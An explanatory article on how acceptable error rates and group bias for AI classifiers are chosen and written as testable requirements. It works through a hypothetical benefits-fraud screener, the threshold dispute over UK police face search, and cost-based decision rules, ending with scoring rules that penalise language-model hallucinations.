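# Acceptable error rates and bias in AI systems: how they are decided and turned into requirements

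## What a requirement on AI errors has to state

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts or classifies will sometimes be wrong. Software that screens benefit claims for fraud flags some honest people and misses some dishonest ones. Software that reads medical images misses some tumours and reports some that do not exist. An acceptable error rate is the largest share of a stated kind of error that the people responsible for a system agree to tolerate. Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in how often or in what way the system errs.

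For every AI system in use, someone decides how much error and bias is acceptable. A regulator may set a figure, or a buyer may write one into a contract. Often a developer just picks a setting that looks reasonable in testing, and nobody outside the project ever discusses it. Several serious views about how to make this choice conflict, but all of them require a figure with a definite meaning, which many of the figures people quote for AI systems lack.

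### Two kinds of error and the rates built from them

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the population where the system operates, is therefore 1%. A model scores every claim, and the system flags those above a chosen threshold.

It can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on a person or case that the system should not have flagged, here an honest claimant. A false negative is a miss, here a fraud that goes through. Suppose the system finds 90% of the frauds and flags 5% of the honest claims:

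| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The system flags 900 of the 1,000 cases that deserve a flag, so its recall is 90% and its false negative rate is 10%. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 cases that do not deserve one, so its false positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 900 of 5,850, or about 15%, which means roughly 17 of every 20 people flagged have done nothing wrong.

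Many people find it odd that a 5% false positive rate can go with flags that are mostly wrong. The explanation lies in the base rate, as the formula shows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the model flags far more honest claims than fraudulent ones, even though it flags only a small share of the honest claims and nearly all of the fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the model would have a precision of 67% with the same recall and false positive rate. A precision figure from one agency is therefore of little use to another unless their base rates match.

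The agency controls the threshold. Suppose it flags only the most suspicious claims, and recall falls to 70% while the false positive rate falls to 1%. The system now catches 700 frauds and wrongly flags 990 people, so precision rises to 41%. Compared with the old setting, it wrongly flags 3,960 fewer people and misses 200 more frauds. Nothing in the model determines which setting is better. Police have raised the threshold on a face-search tool to reduce bias, then lowered it again within a month.

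### Why "95% accurate" is not a requirement

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The benefits system at its first setting gets 94,950 of 100,000 decisions right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A system that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

The same problem occurs with real systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% for melanoma. Melanoma is so rare that software which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts for a card-fraud model now in production. The model caught 8,951 frauds and missed 82, a recall of 99.1%. It also flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more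 than half of its flags were wrong. By most standards the model is still impressive, since those false alarms came out of some 109 million transactions. Yet flagging nothing would have produced a slightly higher accuracy.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error the system makes or who is affected. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's honest claimants filled in the form in a second language, and the system flags 2,000 of them. It also flags 2,950 of the other 89,000 honest claimants. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but it is 20% in the first group and about 3% in the second. The accuracy figure also doesn't show what a flag leads to, which might be a second look at the file or a stopped payment.

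A rate also leaves out volume, because it is a share, whereas a frequency is a count over time. With 250 working days in the year, a 5% false positive rate puts about 20 honest people under suspicion every working day. If the number of claims doubles, so does that count, but the rate stays the same. If the agency screened the same claimants every month and each month's errors were independent, the system would flag about 46% of honest claimants at least once in a year. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads someone's paperwork in March will probably misread it in April. Most honest claimants would then avoid being flagged, while the same ones would be flagged repeatedly. A limit on the monthly rate doesn't distinguish between errors spread across many people and errors repeated on the same people.

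### Acceptable to whom, how often, in which context

A requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do, agreed before anyone accepts the system. Requirements engineers develop these statements by interviewing people with a stake in the system, watching them work, resolving conflicts between them and writing down conditions that a tester can check. In *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023) ask when a particular failure, along with any bias that results, is acceptable, to whom, how often, and in which legal, societal and user context.

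One of their cases is a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Its very good laboratory results were correct for laboratory conditions but did not hold in Thai hospitals. About a fifth of the images there fell short of the quality that its developers had assumed, the model's accuracy dropped, and it disrupted the nurses' work.

Maalej and colleagues observe that stakeholders tend to want a classifier that is as accurate as possible. This is useless as an acceptance condition because no test result could violate it. But an exact figure can be hard to agree on early in a project, so they suggest bands called quality levels, similar to the energy labels on appliances. In their example, precision must reach Level 8 (80 to 89.9%) in the first release and Level 9 (above 90%) in the second, while recall must rise from Level 9 to Level 10 (above 98%).

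People who would argue over an exact figure such as 87% can agree on a band, and the limit can be tightened as a product matures. But bands are coarse enough to hide important differences. For the benefits agency, Level 9 recall could mean anywhere from 20 to 100 missed frauds. Within Level 8 precision, the share of wrong flags can range from one in ten to one in five. Maalej and colleagues leave open which levels are reasonable for which qualities.

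Maalej and colleagues borrow two methods from safety engineering to find where a limit should lie. Failure mode analysis lists the ways a component can fail and works out what each would cause. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works back to the faults that could produce it. For a classifier, this means listing the kinds of wrong prediction, estimating the likelihood and severity of each, and identifying the resulting harm. After this analysis, the parties choose a metric, a limit and a fallback, such as a person who takes over the uncertain cases. This order seems right because it makes the metric depend on the harm. Maalej and colleagues also warn that what people say they would tolerate can differ from what they actually tolerate, so interviews need observation and trials alongside them. The advice rests mainly on their own experience, and they call for studies to test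 it.

"To whom" covers at least three parties. Users work with the system; in the benefits agency, they are the caseworkers who read the flags. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, here the agency itself. (The European Union's AI Act calls it the deployer, and calls the company that develops the system and places it on the market the provider.) Affected persons are those the system makes decisions about, and they often never see it. A false positive may take an hour of the caseworker's time and cost the claimant a month's rent, but only the caseworker is likely to be at the meeting where someone picks the threshold.

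### Why such statements are usually missing

Projects often skip all this. Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in early 2022 for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023). About 17% said their projects documented no requirements, and about a third listed choosing metrics among the hardest tasks. Project leads and data scientists did most of the requirements work, and only 11% of respondents said requirements engineers took part.

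Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed only four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, but the interviews suggest a reason. One interviewee, who had more than 20 years' experience, said that customers do not understand the performance measures. The data scientists then decide by default, usually aiming to improve the model and without knowing much about the setting in which it will work. The same interviewee preferred to give customers the lift, which compares the model with random choice, because most people do not realise that precision depends on the base rate. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population and a model finds them with 60% precision, its lift is 4.

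The benefits system has a high lift: its flags are right 15 times as often as random picks would be. A charity for claimants could still object that 85% of the flags are wrong. Lift measures how much better a model does than random selection, but it can't establish whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

Another, more respectable reason for the gap is that engineers often cannot tell in advance what performance the data will allow, according to an earlier survey that Vogelsang and Borg quote. A customer who insists on 95% recall at the outset may therefore be asking for something nobody can deliver. That would explain vague early targets, but not why targets are often still missing when the system is finished. In *Origins of RE for AI*, the abstract of a talk, Berry describes asking AI developers how they knew that their system did what it should. They pointed to recall and precision,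 but could not name the values that these had to reach.

The most detailed account, *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026), follows a classifier that sorts citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents. The team had written down only 38 of them, including none of the 17 criteria for success. One participant had expected "a high hit rate" and admitted that nobody had defined it. The citizens who write the proposals do not use the classification, and the researchers found no sign that citizens had helped to define or check the categories, though they did not interview any.

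Ferreira and colleagues attribute this only partly to carelessness. Officials who could not say what made a category useful could still reject a bad one when they saw it, so many requirements emerged only through experiments. If that is typical, it would be more realistic to set a provisional limit at the start and a binding one before launch than to follow the textbook rule of fixing every limit before development starts.

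### The parts of a complete requirement

Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a specification for an AI consists of the measures, their acceptable values, and enough information about the context to judge the trade-offs between them. He imagines two programs that find stop signs in images with the same algorithm and the same scores, and concludes that those scores are acceptable in one context and intolerable in the other. The first program collects pictures for training another system. Given 1,000 images, 200 of them with stop signs, it returns 400, of which 190 are right, so recall is 95% and precision is 47.5%. These scores are acceptable because people can remove the errors, and they have only 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. The second program runs in a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check its output, and low precision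 means braking for signs that do not exist and being hit from behind.

A requirement on errors first has to state the kind of failure it covers and define what counts as one. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and finds that the share of notes with a flagged error goes from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changes. Systems that generate text or images may have no single correct output. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) therefore defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response, so the designer has to specify what is unacceptable.

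A requirement that limits one kind of error also needs to limit the other. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), an audit of the author's own software for sorting patients by urgency, describes an acceptance test that measured only recall for critical cases. A version of the model passed by labelling almost every urgent case critical. The card-fraud model was likewise required to reach at least 98% recall, with no limit on false alarms, so a system that flagged every transaction would have met the requirement.

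The requirement must also name the population and the groups within it that must each meet the limit separately. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees pointed out that tools for balancing discrimination exist, but you have to know beforehand which attributes to balance. Combinations of attributes matter too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a test sample can have the right proportions of each sex and each ethnicity and still give a poor estimate for Black women.

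The requirement then has to state a maximum error rate for each task, not one for the whole product. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, gives the example of fabricated citations, whose tolerable rate differs between an exploratory research memo and a brief filed with a court. If volume could grow, the requirement should also cap the number of errors.

A measured rate is only an estimate, so the requirement has to state how much confidence the test must give. Albertini and colleagues tested a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms and had to be right on at least 70% of images. It was right on 35 of 42, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 93%, so even the low end of the interval was just above the limit. If the limit had been 75%, the measured rate would still have been above it, but the interval would have included rates below it, and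 the test would not have settled whether the system met the requirement. Large test sets can also be misleading. Bayizere had 17,942 test rows, but software had generated them all from nine distinct sentences, which is too few to support a conclusion.

Missed cases are especially hard to count. Of the 94,150 claims that the benefits system does not flag, 100 are fraudulent, or about one in 940. An auditor who investigated 1,000 of those claims at random would expect to find one fraud, but might easily find none or three. Anyone who promises the agency 90% recall should therefore have to explain how they arrived at that figure.

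Conditions of use define where the error limit applies. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They search for scenes in which it fails, then check whether each scene falls within the conditions the car is meant for. Failures involving children, who appear small to the detector, fell within those conditions. They treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had properly defined the boundary of the conditions. After a failure, developers can change the system, refine the requirement or narrow the conditions. Narrowing the conditions to exclude fog is legitimate only if something keeps the car off the road in fog, because otherwise the car can still fail there and the failures are just no longer counted.

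That leaves what happens when the system fails. The requirement should name a fallback for the single case, such as abstention, where the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person. It should also name a response for when the measured rate exceeds the limit. For the benefits agency, a complete requirement might read as follows:

> In any year, the system flags at most 2% of honest claimants, and at most 3% in each listed language, age and disability group. It flags at least 60% of fraudulent claims. An annual audit of randomly chosen claims, flagged and unflagged, must show with 95% confidence that each limit is met. The limits apply to new claims on the current form, up to 100,000 a year. No payment stops until a caseworker has read the file. If an audit fails, the agency turns the flags off and returns to random checks.

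The system fails this requirement at its original threshold, where it flags 5% of honest claimants. It meets the overall limits at the higher threshold, but passing also depends on the audit and on how the system treats people who filled in the form in a second language.

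## A police face-search tool and its match threshold

UK police forces have faced the same choice of threshold as the benefits agency, but with a real face-search system. When a camera, phone or doorbell records an unknown suspect, an officer can compare the picture with about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. The images are stored in the Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by forces across the UK. Forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

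### How a search works

The officer uploads a picture. The software finds the face, extracts its features and compares them with the features of faces in the database. It scores how alike the two faces in each comparison are, then lists the highest-scoring faces, called candidates. A trained operator looks through the candidates. If the operator thinks one of them is the right person, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

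Two settings control the list: the maximum number of candidates and the match threshold, which is the lowest score at which a face may appear. Without a threshold, the software always returns the closest faces it has, even if the person in the picture has never been in custody and every candidate is someone else. With a threshold, the list can come back empty, which keeps the wrong people off it but can also exclude the right person.

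The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software for the Home Office in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The hit rate, which is recall applied to searches, is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone.

That second rate counts searches rather than people, and one list in the test could hold up to 200 candidates. It also excludes strangers who appear on a list alongside the right person. An innocent person can therefore come to an investigator's attention without raising the rate. The people at risk are those whose custody images are on file, and most of them will never know that they appeared on a list.

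### What the laboratory measured

The laboratory used pictures of 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the database held another picture of the same person, and in 3,914 it did not.

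With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It is harder to return nobody when the person isn't in the database, and the threshold matters a great deal for this. The table's groups describe the person in the submitted picture, and most of the wrong candidates belong to the same group as that person.

| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
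| Hit rate, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Hit rate, White | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Hit rate, Black | 86.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Hit rate, Black female | 90.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| False positive rate, White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| False positive rate, Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
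| False positive rate, Black female | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes more than nine in ten false positives and lowers the hit rate by less than one percentage point. Raising it to 0.9 removes the rest but lowers the hit rate by another seven points. Misses are also most uneven at 0.9, where a new gap opens because the hit rate falls furthest for Black subjects, to 86.9%, compared with 91.3% for White and 97.9% for Asian subjects.

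The software probably performs worse in real use than these rates indicate. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while pictures in real searches often come from security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so each search compares a face with many more strangers and should produce more false positives at the same threshold.

### A gap that shrinks and grows at once

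Anyone who wants to limit bias has to decide how to measure it, because in these figures raising the match threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the difference between the groups' false positive rates but increases the ratio. At 0.7, the rate is 51.0% for Black subjects and 11.6% for White subjects, a difference of 39.4 percentage points and a ratio of about 4. At 0.8, the difference falls to about 5.5 points, but the ratio rises to more than 130. At 0.85, the ratio is undefined because the White rate is zero.

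Raising the threshold often makes errors much rarer but more lopsided, because wrong candidates for Black subjects tend to score higher than wrong candidates for White subjects. A low threshold lets through plenty of both, while a high one lets through only the top-scoring wrong candidates, almost all of them for Black subjects. The laboratory notes that a threshold makes false positives rarer for every group but worsens the relative imbalance.

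The difference between the two groups' error rates is a better guide than the ratio to how much extra harm the bias does. In 1,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database, a threshold of 0.7 produces 510 false positives for Black subjects and 116 for White subjects. At 0.8 the figures are 55 and fewer than one. Black people in the database are clearly safer at 0.8. The ratio describes how the remaining errors are divided, and someone who cares about equal treatment could reasonably object that at 0.8 almost none of them affect White people. Whether that is unfair in itself depends on which of several competing definitions of fairness between groups is used.

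Ratios also become unreliable when errors are rare. The test included 168 White subjects, with about ten searches each, so a rate of 0.04% is roughly one false positive. One more would have about halved the ratio, and with none the ratio could not have been calculated. The same caution applies to the widely reported finding that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women, which compares 9.9% with 0.1% at the 0.8 threshold. At 0.7 the ratio is about 5, even though a far larger share of searches for Black women produces a false positive than at 0.8.

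The laboratory also worked out who would appear as the top candidate when the right person is absent. Without a threshold, 100 such searches spread evenly over the six groups would all return somebody, including about 20 Black women and 13 White men. At a threshold of 0.7, only 34 would return anybody, including about 13 Black women (37% of the top candidates) and one or two White men (4%). The threshold therefore reduces the number of Black women returned by about a third and the number of White men by about nine-tenths.

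Those figures assume that police search for every group equally often. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, the Black female share of top candidates at a threshold of 0.7 fell from 37% to 9%, and the White male share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests, so 9% is still disproportionately high. Part of the excess comes from the test's evenly balanced database, which contains more Black women than a real one is likely to.

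A cap on each group's rate seems a more useful requirement than a limit on the ratio or difference between groups' rates. It can't be met by making another group worse off, and it doesn't depend on dividing by a number close to zero. A 3% cap on the overall rate would have allowed the 0.8 threshold, at which Black women have a rate of 9.9%. The same cap applied to each group would have ruled out 0.8 and allowed 0.85.

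### When is a difference small enough?

The laboratory calls a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, for instance because there are no false positives; if the variation is not statistically significant; or if the variation has no real consequence for people when the system is in use.

At 0.9 the Cognitec software meets the first condition for false positives, but not for hits. At 0.8 it fails the first two conditions because White subjects had significantly fewer false positives than Black and Asian subjects, men had fewer than women, and people over 41 had fewer than younger people. Whether it meets the third condition then depends on what police do with the list, which the laboratory did not study. At 0.85 the false positive rates still differed, but the differences were not statistically significant.

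A difference is statistically significant, at the usual 5% level, if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a test of 401 people, only 60 of them Black women, a difference that misses this mark could easily still be real. The 1.2% rate for Black women at 0.85 comes from about seven searches. If the software would confuse 2% of all Black women with a stranger, a sample of 60 would include none of those women about 30% of the time, and the test would show no such errors for Black women.

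Running more searches on the same 60 women helps less than the number of searches suggests, because a woman whose face resembles a stranger's will tend to trigger the same error repeatedly. The laboratory knew that a smaller group would have made real differences harder to detect, but under the second condition it would also have made the test easier to pass. A limit that must be proved with stated confidence, like the benefits agency's, avoids this problem because a test too small to prove that the limit is met counts as a failure.

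### The threshold goes up and comes down

Drawing on internal police documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The threshold was lowered the following month.

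At 25,000 searches a month, that drop means about 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. It sounds like a heavy loss to policing, and it may have been one, but the two percentages can't establish that. Roughly,

share of searches with a possible match = share of people who are in the database × hit rate + share who are not × false positive rate

Suppose 14% of searches concern people who are in the database, and the software finds all of them at both settings. Then every lead that disappeared was false, and the police lost no correct leads by raising the threshold. Suppose instead that 56% concern such people and the software never returns a list containing only strangers. Then every lead that disappeared was right, and the hit rate fell from 100% to 25%. The actual share of lost leads that were false must lie between these extremes. Forces could have estimated it by following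 up a random sample of the searches that returned a match only at the lower setting.

The laboratory's results don't settle it either. With good pictures, a higher threshold removed mostly false leads, but poor pictures give lower scores even for the right person, so real searches could lose many more hits. Outsiders also can't look up the police's settings in the table, because the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. It did not give the false positive rate at that setting, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

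The decision stayed out of public view for more than a year. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the department received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published it in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard of the problem only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity.

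### The defence and its critics

There is a serious case for the lower threshold. A possible match is a lead, and police have always followed leads that come to nothing. If a trained operator rejects the wrong faces, a false positive wastes a few minutes, whereas a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. The Home Office argues along these lines, saying that officers treat results as intelligence, that an operator and an investigator both check each match, and that officers must find corroboration before they act. After the test, the police reissued training and guidance. According to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

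Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, said that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches waste police time. DESIblitz's *Home Office Admits Facial Recognition Tech Misidentifies Minorities* reported that police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account, spoke of "a concerning inbuilt bias".

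The defence depends on the human checks, which the laboratory had excluded from its test. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine them, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, gives the main findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some did not make enough enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. Users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

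This weakens the argument for the lower threshold considerably, though it doesn't refute it. Most checks may well work, but the argument holds only if nearly all of them do, because the lower threshold gives staff many more faces to check. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites inspectorate figures showing 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If that share is comparable with the earlier 56%, the system now produces possible matches more often than it did before the threshold first went up.

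A January 2026 arrest shows how the checks can fail. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that officers took him into custody even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. UK forces use face-matching software from several companies, so the case is evidence against the checks more than against Cognitec's algorithm. The police had Choudhury's photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, in 2021, and they now have a second photograph, so one error can raise the chance of another for the same person.

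Nobody has published an error rate for real searches. The Scottish biometrics commissioner said in Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* that nobody could calculate one in Scotland, because the force runs no audits or performance assessments of these searches.

### The replacement

The Home Office's other response is a new algorithm from the company Idemia, which a spokesperson described as having "no statistically significant bias". The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same 401 people. On Idemia's scale, no wrong candidate scored above 3,051 and no right one scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave a hit rate of 100% and no false positives for any group.

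Police searches may not behave like the test. If they did, nobody would have to trade leads against bias, and the dispute over the threshold would disappear. But a database of 19 million images would contain closer lookalikes, which would raise the highest scores for wrong matches, and blurred pictures would lower the scores for correct matches. If the two ranges overlapped, someone would again have to choose between more leads and less bias.

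Error rates differed between groups when the laboratory lowered the threshold far enough to produce errors. At an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The variation across the six groups of ethnicity and sex fell just short of statistical significance, so it would count as equitable under the laboratory's second condition. In a sample this small, there can be no statistically significant bias even when one group's error rate is almost three times another's.

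The Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter operation in 2026. It is unclear whether this has happened, and in November the inspectors still described bias in the software that forces used. That month the government also promised legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for those who use facial recognition, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

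## The view that the best error rate is the one that does least harm overall

The Home Office defended its lower match threshold by weighing wasted minutes against missed offenders. Decision theorists, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, would set the threshold entirely by that kind of comparison. In their view, whether an error rate is acceptable depends only on the harm the errors do. They think the people responsible for a system should estimate the harm from each kind of error, pick the threshold with the lowest total expected harm, and accept the error rates that result. A 5% false positive rate could then be far too high for a system that stops benefit payments and needlessly low for one that picks out files for a second look.

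### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a benefit claim has probability p of being fraudulent. Call the cost of flagging an honest claim C_FP and the cost of missing a fraudulent one C_FN, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. If the agency flags the claim, it does harm only if the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the claim through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the less harmful choice when

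(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the agency should flag a claim even if it is 85% likely to be honest. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the agency doesn't have to value either error in pounds. The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because p already takes it into account. Where fraud is rare, fewer claims reach any given probability.

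The best-known ratio for weighing one kind of error against the other comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The number of guilty people who actually go free for each innocent person convicted depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that reach court, so it need not be ten. Blackstone's ratio is also specific to punishment, and an agency whose flags lead only to a second look at a file would have no reason to use it.

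The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a version of the rule for medical treatment in 1975. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is. This is the same formula, with H as the harm from a false positive and B as the harm from a false negative. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test only between them. Abstention in an AI system can work the same way, with a caseworker's reading of the file in place of the medical test.

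*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the rule for machine learning. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Developers who wanted a different balance of errors usually changed the mix of training examples. Elkan worked out how to do this correctly. To get a threshold of 0.1, for instance, a developer would keep only one in nine of the honest claims. But he argued that rebalancing has little effect on several standard methods, and that it is better to train on the data as they are, estimate each case's probability and apply the threshold afterwards. This helps anyone writing a requirement, because the cost ratio stays visible and the operator can change it without retraining.

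Elkan's costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. He criticises the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data, which lists a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both right decisions. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied. The 1 is really a lost profit, and it should appear as a gain on loans to customers who repay. Either way, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is above one in six, but anyone who used the table to add up a year's lending would get the wrong total. The software library scikit-learn now offers a tool that tunes a threshold to stated costs and demonstrates it on the same loan data.

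### Net benefit and decision curves

The rule gives a threshold for a single case. To compare whole systems, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in 2006. They started from the threshold probability t, the probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would be undecided about treatment. Under the rule, t ÷ (1 − t) equals C_FP ÷ C_FN, so t already contains the cost ratio and can serve as the exchange rate between the two kinds of error:

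net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of cases the system rightly flags, FP the number it wrongly flags, and n the total number of cases. When t is 0.1, each false positive cancels one-ninth of a true positive. A decision curve plots the system's net benefit against t, alongside the net benefit of flagging everybody and that of flagging nobody, which is always zero.

The table gives some points on such curves for the benefits agency's two settings, with net benefit counted in caught frauds per 100,000 claims. (For a full decision curve, the analyst would also move the system's own threshold to match each t.)

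| One caught fraud outweighs | t | Low threshold (900 frauds, 4,950 wrong flags) | High threshold (700 frauds, 990 wrong flags) | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong flags | 2.0% | 801 | 680 | −980 |
| 20 wrong flags | 4.8% | 653 | 651 | −3,950 |
| 10 wrong flags | 9.1% | 405 | 601 | −8,900 |
| 5 wrong flags | 16.7% | −90 | 502 | −18,800 |
| 1 wrong flag | 50% | −4,050 | −290 | −98,000 |

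Compared with having no system, the low threshold does more good than harm only if catching one fraud outweighs wrongly flagging 5.5 claimants. But it also catches 200 more frauds than the high threshold and wrongly flags 3,960 more people, so it is the better setting only if one fraud outweighs 19.8 wrong flags. An agency that judges catching one fraud to be worth ten wrong flags should therefore use the high threshold, even though the low one would also be better than no system. This would be easy to get wrong, because a manager could truthfully report that the system did more good than harm at the low threshold without mentioning that the high threshold would be better still.

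The same arithmetic makes the police dispute more concrete. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, lowering the match threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the hit rate by 0.8 percentage points and the false positive rate by 29.9. That is about 37 extra false lists for every extra correct match if half of all searches concern people in the database, and about 150 if only a fifth do. People might accept either figure if they think a false list takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, but neither if they think each list carries a real risk of a wrongful arrest. Real police searches could give quite different figures.

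### Confidence targets for language models

A language model that is unsure of an answer faces a similar choice between guessing and responding "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing plausible falsehoods partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it.

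Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, propose stating the cost of a mistake in the question itself. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a t of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. Averaged over a test, the score is net benefit, with right answers as the true positives and wrong answers as the false positives.

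Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports results for two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. On accuracy alone o4-mini scores higher, but GPT-5-mini would score higher if a tenth of a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

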